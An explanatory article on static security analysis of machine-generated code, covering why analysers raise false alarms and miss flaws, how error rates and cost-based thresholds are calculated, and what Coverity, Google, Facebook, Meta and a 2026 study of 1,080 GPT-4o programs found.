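# Static safety analysis of machine-generated code: false alarms, missed vulnerabilities and how to set thresholds

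## How static analysers work and why they flag harmless code

A static analyser is a program that checks source code for possible faults without running it. In testing, by contrast, a developer runs the code on chosen inputs and observes what happens. Møller and Schwartzbach point out in *Static Program Analysis* that testing can reveal errors but cannot show their absence, whereas an analyser with suitable approximations can cover every possible execution. Developers use analysers mainly to look for security weaknesses, and they now run them on code written by language models.

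A static analyser raises an alert when code matches one of its rules. An alert on code that is safe in its context is a false alarm, or false positive. Unsafe code that raises no alert is a miss, or false negative. Practical analysers make both errors, often in large numbers. A developer who handles a false alarm has to spend time reading it, but a model that wrote the code can simply rewrite it.

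### From syntax to proof

The simplest analysers match patterns in the syntax. Bandit, an open-source analyser for Python, parses each file into an abstract syntax tree, with a node for every call, assignment and operator, and runs plugins on the nodes. The line `roll = random.randint(1, 6)` produces a call node with the name `random.randint`, and one plugin compares such names with a list of calls to flag. A comment containing the same words produces no call node and so no alert. Semgrep applies the idea to many languages, with rules that look much like the code they match. The pattern `subprocess.run(..., shell=True, ...)` finds every `subprocess.run` call that passes a command to the operating system's shell. It matches whether the command is a fixed string or text a stranger typed into a web form, although the security risk usually depends on that difference.

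Answering it means following the data. Take a web application that looks up a user:

```python
name = request.args["name"]
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

A visitor who sends `' OR '1'='1` as the name changes the query so that it returns every user, an attack called SQL injection. Semgrep's *Taint analysis overview* defines the terms used to detect it. Data from an untrusted source (here `request.args`) is tainted, and the taint spreads through assignments and function calls. The analyser raises an alert if tainted data reaches a sink, which is a dangerous operation (here `cursor.execute`). A sanitizer is a function that makes the data harmless before it reaches the sink.

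CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, does this on a larger scale. It stores the program in a database and models the flow of values as a graph, with an edge wherever a value may pass from one expression to another. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* distinguishes ordinary data flow, which follows a value only while it stays the same, from taint tracking, which also follows values derived from it. In `y = x + 1`, taint tracking continues from `x` to `y`, but ordinary data flow does not. The graph is never exact, because library functions may come without source code, some call targets depend on what happens at run time, and two variables may point to the same object. In each case the analyser either includes an edge or omits it, and an unnecessary edge can cause a false alarm, while a missing one can cause a missed vulnerability.

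The most demanding kind of analysis tries to prove that a fault cannot occur. Abstract interpretation, the best-known method, replaces the exact values a variable might hold with a larger set that is easier to compute with. The lecture slides *Static Analysis* give an example in which the fact x = 42 loosens to x ≥ 40, then to x ≥ 0, then to "x is some integer". If the next line divides by x, the analyser can still prove from x ≥ 40 that no division by zero happens. Once the fact has loosened to x ≥ 0, the proof fails, and the analyser raises an alert on a line that always divides by 42. An analyser that accounts for every value that can reach a line can guarantee that the fault won't occur there when it raises no alert, but it has to raise one wherever the proof fails. Neither Bandit nor CodeQL offers this guarantee.

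### Why no analyser is exact

A better tool could remove many of these errors, but no tool could remove them all. A lecture handout, *program analysis*, sketches the reason. Suppose someone had written a function `divides_by_zero` that took any program and always answered correctly whether it ever divides by zero. Now build this program out of an arbitrary program `p` and an input `i`:

```
oops(p, i):
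    run p on i
    return 5 / 0
```

If `p` contains no division by zero of its own, `oops` divides by zero exactly when `p` finishes. (If `p` does contain one, `oops` can be written to intercept it.) So we could use `divides_by_zero` to determine whether any given program would ever stop. That is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves it. In the early 1950s, Henry Rice extended the result to every question about what a program does, except those with the same answer for all programs. This is known as Rice's theorem.

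An analyser can tell whether a file contains a call to `random.randint`, because that depends only on the program's text. Whether untrusted input can change a query depends on how the program behaves when it runs. Errors arise when someone treats an answer about the text as an answer about the behaviour.

An analyser that has to stop and give an answer therefore works on a simplified model of the program. An over-approximating model includes everything the real program can do and some things it cannot, while an under-approximating model leaves out some real behaviour. According to Simon Fraser University's *Static Analysis and Dataflow Analysis*, an over-approximating ("sound") analysis finds every violation of the property it checks but may raise false alarms, and an under-approximating ("complete") one reports only real violations but may miss some.

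Most commercial and open-source security analysers both raise false alarms and miss vulnerabilities. By default, Semgrep treats a function's output as tainted if its input is tainted, an over-approximation that can flag harmless code. Its free version does not follow taint from one function into another, an under-approximation that can miss vulnerabilities. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) notes that pattern rules cannot detect a missing authorisation check or a flaw in business logic, because there is no telltale construct to match.

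### Where false alarms come from

Rice's theorem explains why some false alarms are unavoidable. It explains rather few of the ones that developers actually meet, as a case from the OWASP Benchmark shows. OWASP is a non-profit organisation for software security, and its benchmark consists of 2,740 small Java web programs, each of which contains either a real vulnerability or a decoy that only resembles one. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, describe case 00105, which in outline runs like this:

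```java
String param = cookie.getValue();      // untrusted
int num = 106;
String bar = (7 * 18) + num > 200
             ? "This_should_always_happen"
             : param;
String sql = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name='" + bar + "'";
```

The expression 7 × 18 + 106 equals 232, so the condition is always true. `bar` therefore always holds the constant, and the cookie never reaches the query. An analyser that treats both branches as possible still finds a path from `param` to `sql` and reports SQL injection.

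A compiler could work out the sum, so the problem is not undecidable. Many analysers skip such reasoning because tracking which paths are feasible through millions of lines of code is slow, but one vendor, SonarSource, has left it out on principle. Its *Takeaways from building a SAST product* (2019) argues that an analyser should report a vulnerability in a branch that never runs today, because the branch will probably run one day. Because of this and similar disagreements with OWASP's labels, the company excluded 372 of the 1,572 injection cases. It had earlier measured a false-alarm rate of 30%; on the remaining 1,200 cases the rate was 1%. Some of the fall may reflect further work on the analyser, but much of it plainly comes from a different view of what counts as a false alarm. Any such count needs a security oracle, which is a source of truth for judging alerts, such as expert labels,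 security tests or working exploits, and the result can depend as much on the oracle as on the tool.

Programmers routinely put up with this kind of false alarm and change their code to satisfy the compiler. For example, Java's compiler rejects `int n = true ? 1 : "one";` although the string can never reach `n`.

Paths can also be impossible because of how a program stores its data. In another case that Xiong and Zhang describe, the code puts a constant and an untrusted value into the same map and then takes out the constant:

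```java
map.put("keyA", "a_Value");
map.put("keyB", param);                 // untrusted
String bar = (String) map.get("keyA");  // always "a_Value"
Runtime.getRuntime().exec("echo " + bar);
```

CodeQL and Semgrep both raise an alert because neither tracks the map's keys separately. Once a tainted value goes into the map, they treat every value that comes out as tainted. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with a list, where the program removes the first element and then reads a position that holds a safe string.

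A second cause is a safety check that the rule does not include. Consider a page that lets visitors choose which table to view:

```python
table = request.args["table"]
if table not in {"books", "authors"}:
    abort(400)
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM " + table)
```

The check leaves only two possible values, both harmless. Semgrep's taint rules, however, treat an expression as sanitized only if it matches a pattern the rule's author has listed, so a rule that lists only `escape(...)` will flag this code. Real checks can be spread over many more steps. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) sorted 500 false alarms from Java projects into five groups by main cause. In the largest group, a path constraint or a sanitizer in the code prevented the reported problem. In one example, CodeQL warned that a user of Apache Jena, a database project, might delete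 arbitrary files. Before deleting anything, the code turns the user's text into a dataset name, looks the name up in a registry, resolves the path inside a fixed directory, and checks that the target exists and is not a symbolic link. A reviewer can follow these steps in a few minutes, but a query written for Java programs in general has no entry for one project's registry.

Adding more sanitizers to the rule reduces false alarms, but a looser list can also hide real vulnerabilities. By default, Semgrep treats everything inside an expression that matches a sanitizer pattern as clean, so the pattern `sanitize(...)` also suppresses an alert on `sanitize(sink("taint"))`, where the dangerous call runs before the sanitizer.

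The third cause is input that looks untrusted and is not, given how people use the program:

```python
path = sys.argv[1]
print(open(path).read())
```

If a rule counts command-line arguments as a source, the analyser will warn that an attacker could read any file on the machine. This is a false alarm if the machine's owner runs the script by hand, because the owner could open the file anyway. If a web server runs the same script on text from visitors, the alert is correct. The code is identical in both cases and doesn't show who supplies the arguments. Often the missing fact is in another file of the project. In one OWASP case, a helper called `getTheValue()` appears to fetch a request parameter but returns the constant string "bar". In another, the code names a weak encryption mode as its default, but a configuration file selects a sound one.

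Finally, some rules match a construct whatever the task needs it for. Bandit's *blacklist calls* include rule B311, which flags Python's ordinary random-number functions on the ground that they are unsuitable for security purposes. That is a good reason to keep them away from passwords. It has no bearing on this line:

```python
time.sleep(random.uniform(0, 5))   # spread out the retries
```

The developers of DAOS, an open-source storage system, got the same warning in their test code and silenced it with a note that this was only test code. Bandit gives the rule low severity, so a team can also prevent it from blocking code by acting only on alerts of medium severity and above. Setting the threshold for a rule-based analyser means choosing which rules, severities and confidence levels are enough to block code.

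In the B311 case, a programmer could also clear the alert by using a different random-number function. With a task-bound false alarm, any rewrite that clears the alert breaks the program. In one benchmark that Lunghi and colleagues used, the specification requires a server to accept connections on all network addresses, and a rule flags exactly that, so every correct program triggers the alert.

### Counting the errors

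Four counts describe how an analyser performs on a set of programs whose true status somebody has established. Here they are for CodeQL on the OWASP Benchmark, worked out from the totals and percentages that Xiong and Zhang report:

| | Unsafe programs | Safe programs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,373 (correct alerts) | 904 (false alarms) |
| Not flagged | 42 (misses) | 421 (correct silence) |
| Total | 1,415 | 1,325 |

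Five rates follow, and people confuse them constantly:

- The false-alarm rate, *a*, is the share of safe programs that the analyser flags: 904 / 1,325 = 68.2%.
- The miss rate, *m*, is the share of unsafe programs that it does not flag: 42 / 1,415 = 3.0%.
- Recall is the share of unsafe programs that it does flag, or 1 − *m*: 97.0%.
- Precision is the share of flagged programs that are unsafe: 1,373 / 2,277 = 60.3%.
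- The base rate, *v*, is the share of all programs that are unsafe before any check: 1,415 / 2,740 = 51.6%.

None of these measures is enough on its own to judge a tool. An analyser that flags every line finds all the vulnerabilities but is useless, as OWASP points out. OWASP's benchmark therefore scores tools by recall minus the false-alarm rate, which gives zero to an analyser that flags everything, flags nothing or guesses at random. On Xiong and Zhang's overall figures, CodeQL scores about 29 points out of 100, Semgrep about 16, and SonarQube and Joern about one each. SonarQube, SonarSource's analyser, flagged 95.6% of the unsafe programs and 94.6% of the safe ones. Joern, an open-source tool that ran with only a handful of default rules, flagged 8.2% and 7.2%.

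Combining the four tools increased false alarms. Of the 1,325 safe programs, 1,303 (98.3%) triggered a warning from at least one tool. The false alarms also overlapped heavily, and only 14 came from CodeQL alone. Agreement between analysers is therefore weaker evidence of a real vulnerability than it looks, because they tend to take the same shortcuts.

These rates are not a reliable guide to ordinary code. Every safe program in the benchmark contains a decoy, and ordinary safe programs, many of which never touch a database or a shell, would presumably draw fewer alerts. But OWASP warns that most real applications are harder to analyse than its tests, which could offset this. A false-alarm rate per program is also hard to interpret without knowing roughly how long the programs are. If each of 50 places in a safe program has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least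 one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With five such places, it is about 5%.

### The effect of the base rate

Precision depends on the analyser and also on the code it examines. Written out in terms of the other rates:

precision = *v*(1 − *m*) / [*v*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *v*)*a*]

An analyser's precision depends on how many of the programs it checks are unsafe. Suppose an imaginary analyser flags 15% of safe programs and misses 20% of unsafe ones. In a batch of 1,000 programs of which 2% are unsafe, it flags 16 of the 20 unsafe programs and 147 of the 980 safe ones. Its precision is 16 / 163, just under 10%, so about nine in ten alerts are false. In a batch of 1,000 programs of which 40% are unsafe, the same analyser flags 320 of the 400 unsafe programs and 90 of the 600 safe ones. Its precision is then 320 / 410, or 78%, so about one in five alerts is false.

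The often-repeated claim that static analysers produce "90% false positives" means that 90% of alerts are false, not that the analyser flags 90% of safe programs. In the first batch above, that share of false alerts goes with a false-alarm rate of 15%. *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (2025) measured a similar share by running CodeQL, Infer and Cppcheck on the Linux kernel and two other large, well-maintained C projects to look for three kinds of memory fault. Of the 364 warnings labelled by hand, only 45 were real bugs, so 88% were false. The study didn't count the safe places that drew no warning, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated. Xiong and Zhang's sample of 50 CodeQL alerts from real Java projects, 31 of them false, has the same limitation.

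A figure like 88% also depends on the code it was measured on. Projects that experts have reviewed for years have relatively few bugs left to find, which lowers precision. Lunghi and colleagues describe model-written code as often insecure. If that holds for a given model and task, the same rules' warnings will be correct more often than their reputation suggests, even though the rules flag the same share of safe programs.

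Research on repeated sampling, where a model writes many answers and a checker picks out the acceptable ones, often uses "false positive" for a bad answer that the checker accepts, because a "positive" there is a pass. In security analysis a positive is an alert, so a bad program that gets through is a false negative, or a miss. Evidence that "false positives" do harm in repeated sampling is therefore evidence about the harm of misses, and is no reason to make a security check more lenient.

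## When people read the alerts: Coverity, Google and Facebook

An alert usually consists of a line number and a short message. The developer who receives it has to work out whether the code is really unsafe, which can mean reading a good deal of code that the alert does not mention. Kosman (2025), in *Vulnhalla*, gives a small C program as an example, which in outline runs like this:

```c
#define SIZE 16
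char dest[SIZE + 1];
char *src;
size_t n = read_input(&src);   // stops after 16 characters
memcpy(dest, src, n + 1);      // CodeQL raises an alert here
```

CodeQL flags the last line because the program uses the size of the source to set how much it copies. If the source were larger than the destination, the copy would overwrite whatever lies next to the destination in memory. That cannot happen here because a loop in `read_input` stops after 16 characters, but a developer has to open that function to find this out.

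### How long the reading takes

Kosman's *Flaw And Order*, a talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2025, reports the results of running CodeQL on four open-source projects. CodeQL raised 929 alerts on curl, a tool for transferring data, 6,409 on the database Redis, 36,361 on the Linux kernel and 46,589 on the video software FFmpeg, for a total of 90,288. Reading them at three minutes each would take one person 4,514 hours, or about two years of nine-hour working days. Kosman had already picked rules whose alerts would be critical if correct, so leaving out trivial rules would not have reduced the number.

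Three minutes may be optimistic. Staff at the Chinese technology company Tencent estimate about ten minutes per reading, and a second person checks every alert that the first dismisses. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, interviewed five of the company's developers and reviewers and collected 433 alerts from its advertising software, covering three common kinds of bug. Of these, 328 (76%) were false. The share rises above 90% if it includes the records that the researchers left out, many because the surrounding code was missing. At 90%, Tencent's staff spend 20 minutes on each of nine false alarms and 10 minutes on the one real bug, or just over three hours of reading for every real bug.

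Other large organisations have similar figures. Red Hat, the open-source software company, reported in June 2026 that people had labelled about 80% of some 8,000 alerts from more than 200 software packages as false.

All these percentages, and the "false positive rates" that Coverity, Google and Facebook quote, are shares of alerts, not false-alarm rates in the sense of *a*.

### Coverity and the loss of trust

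Spending three hours to find a serious bug may be reasonable, but that calculation assumes that developers keep reading carefully when nine alerts in ten are false. Coverity, a company that began selling a static analyser in 2002, found that they often don't. By the end of 2009 it had about 700 customers, who used the tool on more than a billion lines of code. Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010), in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, report that problems easily arise when more than 30% of alerts are false. People ignore the tool, and true bugs get lost among the false ones. Distrust also leads people to label complicated true bugs as false, which lowers their trust further. If the first three or so reports are false, people tend to dismiss the tool.

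A noisier tool can therefore lead to fewer fixed bugs, even if it finds more. Suppose, with invented figures, that a codebase contains 100 bugs. A quiet analyser finds 40 of them and raises 10 false alarms, so 20% of its alerts are false. Developers take it seriously and fix 70% of the bugs it reports, or 28. A noisy analyser finds 80 bugs but raises 720 false alarms, so 90% of its alerts are false. If developers worn out by false alarms fix only 20% of the bugs it reports, they fix 16. The noisy analyser has twice the recall, but developers would have to fix at least 35% of the bugs it reports to match the quiet one.

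Coverity aimed to keep false alarms below 20% of alerts for its established checks. When it had to choose, it typically preferred raising fewer false alarms to finding more bugs. The 20% target comes from a vendor's experience, and nobody varied the share of false alarms to measure how developers responded. It also reflects how Coverity sold its product. Its engineers would run the tool on a potential customer's code in the morning and present the results that afternoon, with no time to pick out the good ones, so a run of false alarms could lose the sale.

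Even true alerts could start the cycle of distrust, because customers tended to label confusing reports as false. One programmer wrongly insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one position past the end of an array. For many years Coverity gave up on checking for concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other. It gave up because these errors were hard to explain to many users, even though they were not especially difficult to find.

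### Google's effective false positives

Google failed three times to get its developers to use FindBugs, an open-source analyser for Java. In 2006 a small team ran it every night and put the results on a dashboard, which few people visited. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on its warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640, or 16% of those reviewed. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports that many of the warnings pointed to real bugs that were not important enough to fix. In the third attempt, the team posted warnings as comments during code review, when a colleague reads a change before it enters the codebase. Google dropped this in 2011, partly because developers had lost confidence in the results.

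Google's engineers came to judge an alert by what developers do about it. They call it an *effective false positive* if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it. This includes a correct alert that the developer doesn't understand and ignores, but not an incorrect one that still leads the developer to change the code, perhaps to make it easier to read.

One check, for example, flagged calls that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week a developer complained that the check was wrong, but it was correct every time, because the function accepts only the placeholder `%s` and the developer had used a different one. The team rewrote the message to explain this, and the complaints stopped. A conventional count of false alarms would have shown no problem with this check.

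The definition relies on developers to judge whether an alert is correct, which is risky in security. Ami, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *False negative*, interviewed 20 people who use security analysers, and several distrusted developers' judgement of alerts. One said that junior developers do not understand the impact of a vulnerability. Another warned that people dismiss new alerts because they look like earlier ones they dismissed.

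Google allows a different share of effective false positives at each stage of development. A check that stops code from compiling must produce none. A check that comments during code review must stay below 10%, a figure the first author admits to choosing "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seems to suit developers. Tricorder, the platform that runs the code-review checks, gives developers two buttons, "Please fix" and "Not useful". If clicks on "Not useful" pass 10%, the Tricorder team switches the check off until its author improves it. In January 2018 developers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" 250 times, a ratio of about 5%. These numbers exclude alerts that developers ignored without clicking either button, so the share of effective false positives was probably higher.

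Some teams at Google ask for a gate, a check that blocks a change until somebody fixes it. These teams usually have highly specific rules of their own that raise no false alarms.

### Facebook: the same analysis at a different time

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes two ways of using Infer, an analyser that looks for crashes and similar faults. At first, Infer ran nightly on the company's whole Android codebase. Its team went through the results and assigned 20 to 30 of them to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The team thought that fewer than 20% of the alerts were false, which would meet Coverity's target, but developers fixed almost none of them. The team then had Infer comment on each new change during code review, and developers fixed more than 70% of what it reported, even though the analysis and the share of false alarms had not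 changed.

Facebook's developers gave two explanations. To deal with an alert from the nightly list, they had to stop their current work and recall how some other piece of code worked, whereas during code review they were already thinking about the relevant code. The nightly alerts also often went to someone with little connection to the problem, since the person who caused it might have moved to other work or left the company. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) adds that an engineer can easily have hundreds of tasks waiting, and that a very important warning can be overlooked among noisy ones of lower priority.

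The comparison is imperfect because the nightly run covered old code, while the code-review comments concerned faults that a developer had just introduced. Bugs that survive in old code often do little harm, because testing or users would have exposed worse ones. Similarly, in Google's surveys, developers considered 74% of the problems flagged at compile time to be real, against 21% of those found in code already in the codebase. Some of Facebook's improvement may therefore have come from showing developers bugs that mattered more. Whatever the cause, neither the false-alarm rate nor precision would have predicted the improvement, because both depend on the analyser and the code, whereas the improvement was in how developers responded to the alerts.

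### When an alert is worth raising

Leaving trust aside for the moment, there is a simple rule for when to raise an alert. Let *p* be the probability that a piece of code contains a fault, given what the analyser has found. If the analyser raises an alert, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that the alert is false, at a cost of *C*_false. If it stays silent, there is a probability of *p* that it misses a fault, at a cost of *C*_miss. Raising the alert is cheaper on average when

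(1 − *p*) × *C*_false < *p* × *C*_miss

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss)

The right-hand side is the threshold. The rule is a special case of Elkan's (2001) result for any decision between two classes, from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Elkan warns that people often get the costs wrong by measuring them from different baselines. A true alert also takes time to read, and the fault takes time to fix, so *C*_miss must mean the extra cost of missing the fault compared with catching it.

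Suppose a false alarm takes a quarter of an hour to dismiss and a developer's time costs $100 an hour, so *C*_false is $25. Now consider two kinds of fault:

- A badly formatted log message costs $5 if the analyser misses it. The threshold is 25 / 30, or 83%, so the analyser should stay silent unless it is nearly sure.
- A flaw that exposes customer records costs $50,000. The threshold is 25 / 50,025, or 0.05%. An alert is worth raising even if 1,999 out of 2,000 such alerts are false.

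In the second case, the analyser should raise an alert even though the code is almost certainly safe. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

By this rule, even some very noisy checks are worth reading. The CodeQL check that flagged the `memcpy` call produced 189 alerts in Kosman's tests on real projects. After a language model filtered out most of them, Kosman confirmed two real vulnerabilities, one in Redis, a widely used database, and one in the gaming software Libretro. If those were the only real ones, about 1% of the alerts were correct. Reading all 189 by hand at three minutes each would have taken about nine and a half hours, or under five hours per vulnerability.

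### Why companies accepted more misses

The rule can be applied in reverse to work out how bad a false alarm would have to be, compared with a miss, to justify the companies' limits. Google wants at least 90% of a code-review check's alerts to lead to action. If 90% were the right threshold for the probability of a fault, a false alarm would have to be nine times as bad as a miss. Coverity's target of 20% false alarms implies that it is four times as bad. Hardly anyone would accept either ratio for a security hole. Nearly all of the 20 people whom Ami and colleagues interviewed preferred extra false alarms to extra misses, and some would accept a tool even if 80% or more of its alerts were false. One, who worked on car sensors, described a bug that cost a couple of million after managers decided that a fix was too minor to run the analysers on.

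Those interviews probably overstate how much noise people will put up with. Half of the interviewees had volunteered after a survey about security tools, and the rest came through the researchers' professional contacts. One of them had told a former employer that a tool with 80% false alarms was a waste of time. Another said 100 false alarms would be fine if there were real problems among them, but had abandoned a tool that produced many alerts and no real vulnerabilities.

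Part of the explanation is that the rule treats each alert separately, whereas a false alarm also affects how people treat the next one. Suppose that each false alarm leads developers to ignore, on average, *d* true alerts that they would otherwise have acted on. Its full cost is then *C*_false + *d* × *C*_miss, and the threshold becomes

(*C*_false + *d* × *C*_miss) / (*C*_false + (1 + *d*) × *C*_miss)

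If one true alert goes unread for every ten false alarms, *d* is 0.1. The threshold for the $50,000 flaw then rises from 0.05% to about 9%. It would stay above 9% however expensive the flaw was, because the loss from unread true alerts grows with the cost of the flaw. This calculation ignores any trust that true alerts restore, and *d* may be close to zero when a model rewrites the code and nobody reads the alerts. When people do read them, even a small loss of trust can matter more than the time spent reading.

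Lost trust alone doesn't justify a threshold anywhere near 90%, however. Each false alarm would have to make developers ignore nine true ones, which is hard to believe unless they abandon the tool altogether. Many of the bugs these companies were looking for would probably have done little harm if missed. In its week with FindBugs, Google had found many real bugs that nobody needed to fix, and the company can correct a fault in an online service by quickly releasing a new version. Tests and human reviewers also catch some of what an analyser misses, and most of the practitioners Ami and colleagues spoke to relied on manual review for this.

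The people choosing the tools also had reasons to prefer ones that reported fewer errors. A false alarm annoys someone immediately, but a missed bug is invisible until it causes damage, and even then few people blame the analyser. Bessey and colleagues describe a customer that fixed about 1,200 of the roughly 2,400 errors its version of the tool had reported, then upgraded to a better version that reported 3,600. The manager was furious because the upgrade seemed to undo his team's work and because the old version had missed so much. Some customers refused to upgrade, which guaranteed that their error counts would keep falling.

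Where missing a bug could do serious harm, companies do accept more false alarms. Tencent built its analyser to miss as few bugs as possible, and its second reader guards against developers who dismiss a real bug out of habit. Facebook tolerates more false alarms in security than elsewhere, but limits who sees them. Its security analyser, Zoncolan, comments directly on a developer's change only for types of vulnerability where its alerts are very reliable. Less certain alerts go to a security engineer on call, and the rest go on a list for security specialists, who expect to sift through them. When a specialist finds a false alarm, Zoncolan's developers use it to refine the rule. People acted on about 80% of Zoncolan's reports, and the tool detected 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs, more than either manual security reviews or reports from outsiders. In six months it caught 211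 severe problems in new changes and 122 in existing code.

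## Measuring error rates on generated code: Meta's detector and 1,080 hand-checked programs

Google and Facebook know which of their checks are noisy because they record what developers do with the alerts. Those records cover only code that an analyser flagged, so they can't be used to calculate the false-alarm rate or the miss rate. Estimating both requires someone to judge which programs in a set are unsafe and compare those judgments with the alerts. For code written by language models, Meta did this in 2023 with a few hundred short samples, and two researchers in Germany did it in 2026 with 1,080 programs.

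### Meta's Insecure Code Detector

The Insecure Code Detector is a static analyser with about 189 rules for eight programming languages. The rules cover 50 entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weakness types. Some rules use Semgrep's pattern language, others use weggli (a search tool for C and C++), and the rest are plain text patterns. The detector also handles incomplete code that a compiler would reject, which is useful because models sometimes produce it.

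Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) built the detector for *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, a benchmark of how often models suggest insecure code. They ran it over open-source projects and turned the matches into two kinds of test. In one, the tested model receives the ten lines before a match and continues them. In the other, it receives only an instruction, which a language model wrote from the matching code. The detector flagged 30% of answers on average across seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families.

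To check the detector, the team labelled 50 completions per language by hand as secure or insecure. Overall, the detector had 96% precision and 79% recall, so it missed about one insecure completion in five.

In 2024 Meta released Code Shield, which uses the detector to filter model output. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, describe its two layers. The first looks for worrying patterns and takes up to 60 milliseconds. If it finds one, the second layer runs a more thorough analysis, which takes about 300 milliseconds. About 90% of checks end at the first layer, so the average delay is about a tenth of a second. This saves time, but it means that the second layer can correct the first layer's false alarms and not its misses, because it never analyzes code that the first has passed. Wan and colleagues say that Code Shield is not a complete solution, and they recommend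 further analysis before the code ships.

### What 50 completions can show

Suppose an analyser is right about 48 programs out of 50, or 96%. The simplest 95% confidence interval for its true rate is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here runs from 90.6% to 101.4%. The upper end is impossible, because this formula works badly near 0% and 100%. Wilson's interval avoids the problem:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

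With *p* = 0.96, *n* = 50 and *z* = 1.96, it runs from 87% to 99%.

Even this is too optimistic for the detector, because neither precision nor recall uses all 50 completions. Precision depends only on the flagged ones and recall only on the insecure ones. If the detector flagged 30% of the labelled completions, as it did across the benchmark, a typical language might have had counts like these, which are invented to fit the published rates:

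| | Insecure | Secure |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 1 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 31 |

Precision is then 14/15, or 93% (interval 70% to 99%), and recall is 14/18, or 78% (interval 55% to 91%). The false-alarm rate is 1/32, or 3%, but its interval runs from under 1% to 16%. Someone using the detector on PHP, for example, couldn't tell from such a sample whether it would flag one safe program in a hundred or one in seven.

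On the same assumption, the 400 completions would include about 120 alerts, 115 of them correct, and 146 insecure completions. Pooling the languages narrows the interval for precision to 91–98% and for recall to 71–85%. By these counts, the detector would have classified about 91% of all completions correctly, close to the "accuracy of 90%" that Wan and colleagues quote elsewhere in their paper.

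Confidence intervals account only for chance, and a larger sample of the same kind would still have had other problems. The test prompts came from places where the detector's own rules had already matched, so if a model repeats the original mistake, the rules can probably recognise it. Recall is likely to be lower on code with other kinds of weakness. The detector also looks for insecure practices rather than specific vulnerabilities, so an alert on a risky way of copying text in C may count as correct even if the text always fits in the destination.

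The 96% precision also depends heavily on the prompts, which were chosen to draw out insecure code. In the pooled counts, the detector flags 5 of 254 secure completions, a false-alarm rate of 2%. If only 2% of completions were insecure, as might be true of everyday requests, the detector's precision would be about 45%.

### How later papers used the 96%

Bhatt and colleagues claimed only that their detector was accurate enough to measure a model's overall tendency to write insecure code. Later papers have applied its precision figure more broadly. In *Give LLMs a Security Course*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a system that adds security advice to a model's prompt, and used the detector to score code from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models. They give the detector's precision as 96%. Their tasks came from Meta's benchmark, but the prompts also contained retrieved code examples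 and security advice, and three of the four models were newer than the original sample. With the advice, the share of code that passed rose from 61% to 73% on average.

Their example suggests why the old error rates might not apply. The advice is to avoid `sprintf`, a C function that writes text into memory without checking that it fits, and the model switches to `snprintf`, which takes a size limit. A rule that flags `sprintf` no longer matches, even if the model passes the wrong limit. Such advice could remove flaws the detector can find and leave more of the ones it misses.

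It is possible to work out how much this would matter. If *f* is the share of programs flagged, then

*f* = *v*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *v*)*a*

and so

*v* = (*f* − *a*) / (1 − *m* − *a*)

With a false-alarm rate of 2% and a miss rate of 21%, a fall in flagged code from 39% to 27% means that the share of insecure code fell from 48% to 32%. If the advice also raised the miss rate to 35%, the share would have fallen only to 40%, and almost half of the apparent improvement would disappear. Lin and colleagues' system may well work, but a precision figure from 2023 isn't enough to determine how much it reduces insecure code.

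In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) kept Meta's prompts but replaced Meta's detector with CodeGuru, Amazon's analyser, because they thought pattern matching could be inaccurate. A larger set of hand-labelled programs is now available for evaluating Semgrep and CodeQL.

### The 1,080 programs

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, used 108 programming tasks, each designed to elicit one weakness from a list of the 25 most dangerous. GPT-4o had written ten programs for each task, criticising and revising its own code. One reviewer read all 1,080 programs, a second read one per task, and a faculty expert settled disagreements. They labelled 39% of the programs vulnerable.

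The two reviewers' agreement was 0.94 as measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if reviewers agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. With 39% of programs vulnerable, 0.94 corresponds to about three disagreements in 108 programs. This shows that the reviewers applied the same standard, though both could have overlooked the same flaw.

Semgrep had a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.54 against these labels, and CodeQL 0.67 and 0.34. Firouzi and Ghafari don't give false-alarm rates, but these follow from the published figures. For Semgrep:

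1. 39% of 1,080 is 421 vulnerable programs, which leaves 659 safe ones.
2. A recall of 0.54 means that Semgrep flagged 0.54 × 421 = 227 of the vulnerable programs and missed 194.
3. A precision of 0.52 means that those 227 were 52% of everything it flagged, so it flagged 227 / 0.52 = 437 programs.
4. The other 210 were false alarms, and the remaining 449 safe programs drew no alert.
5. The false-alarm rate is 210 / 659, or about 32%.

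The same calculation gives CodeQL 143 correct alerts, 278 misses and 70 false alarms, for a false-alarm rate of about 11%. Because the published figures are rounded, Semgrep's rate could be off by up to two percentage points and CodeQL's by up to one.

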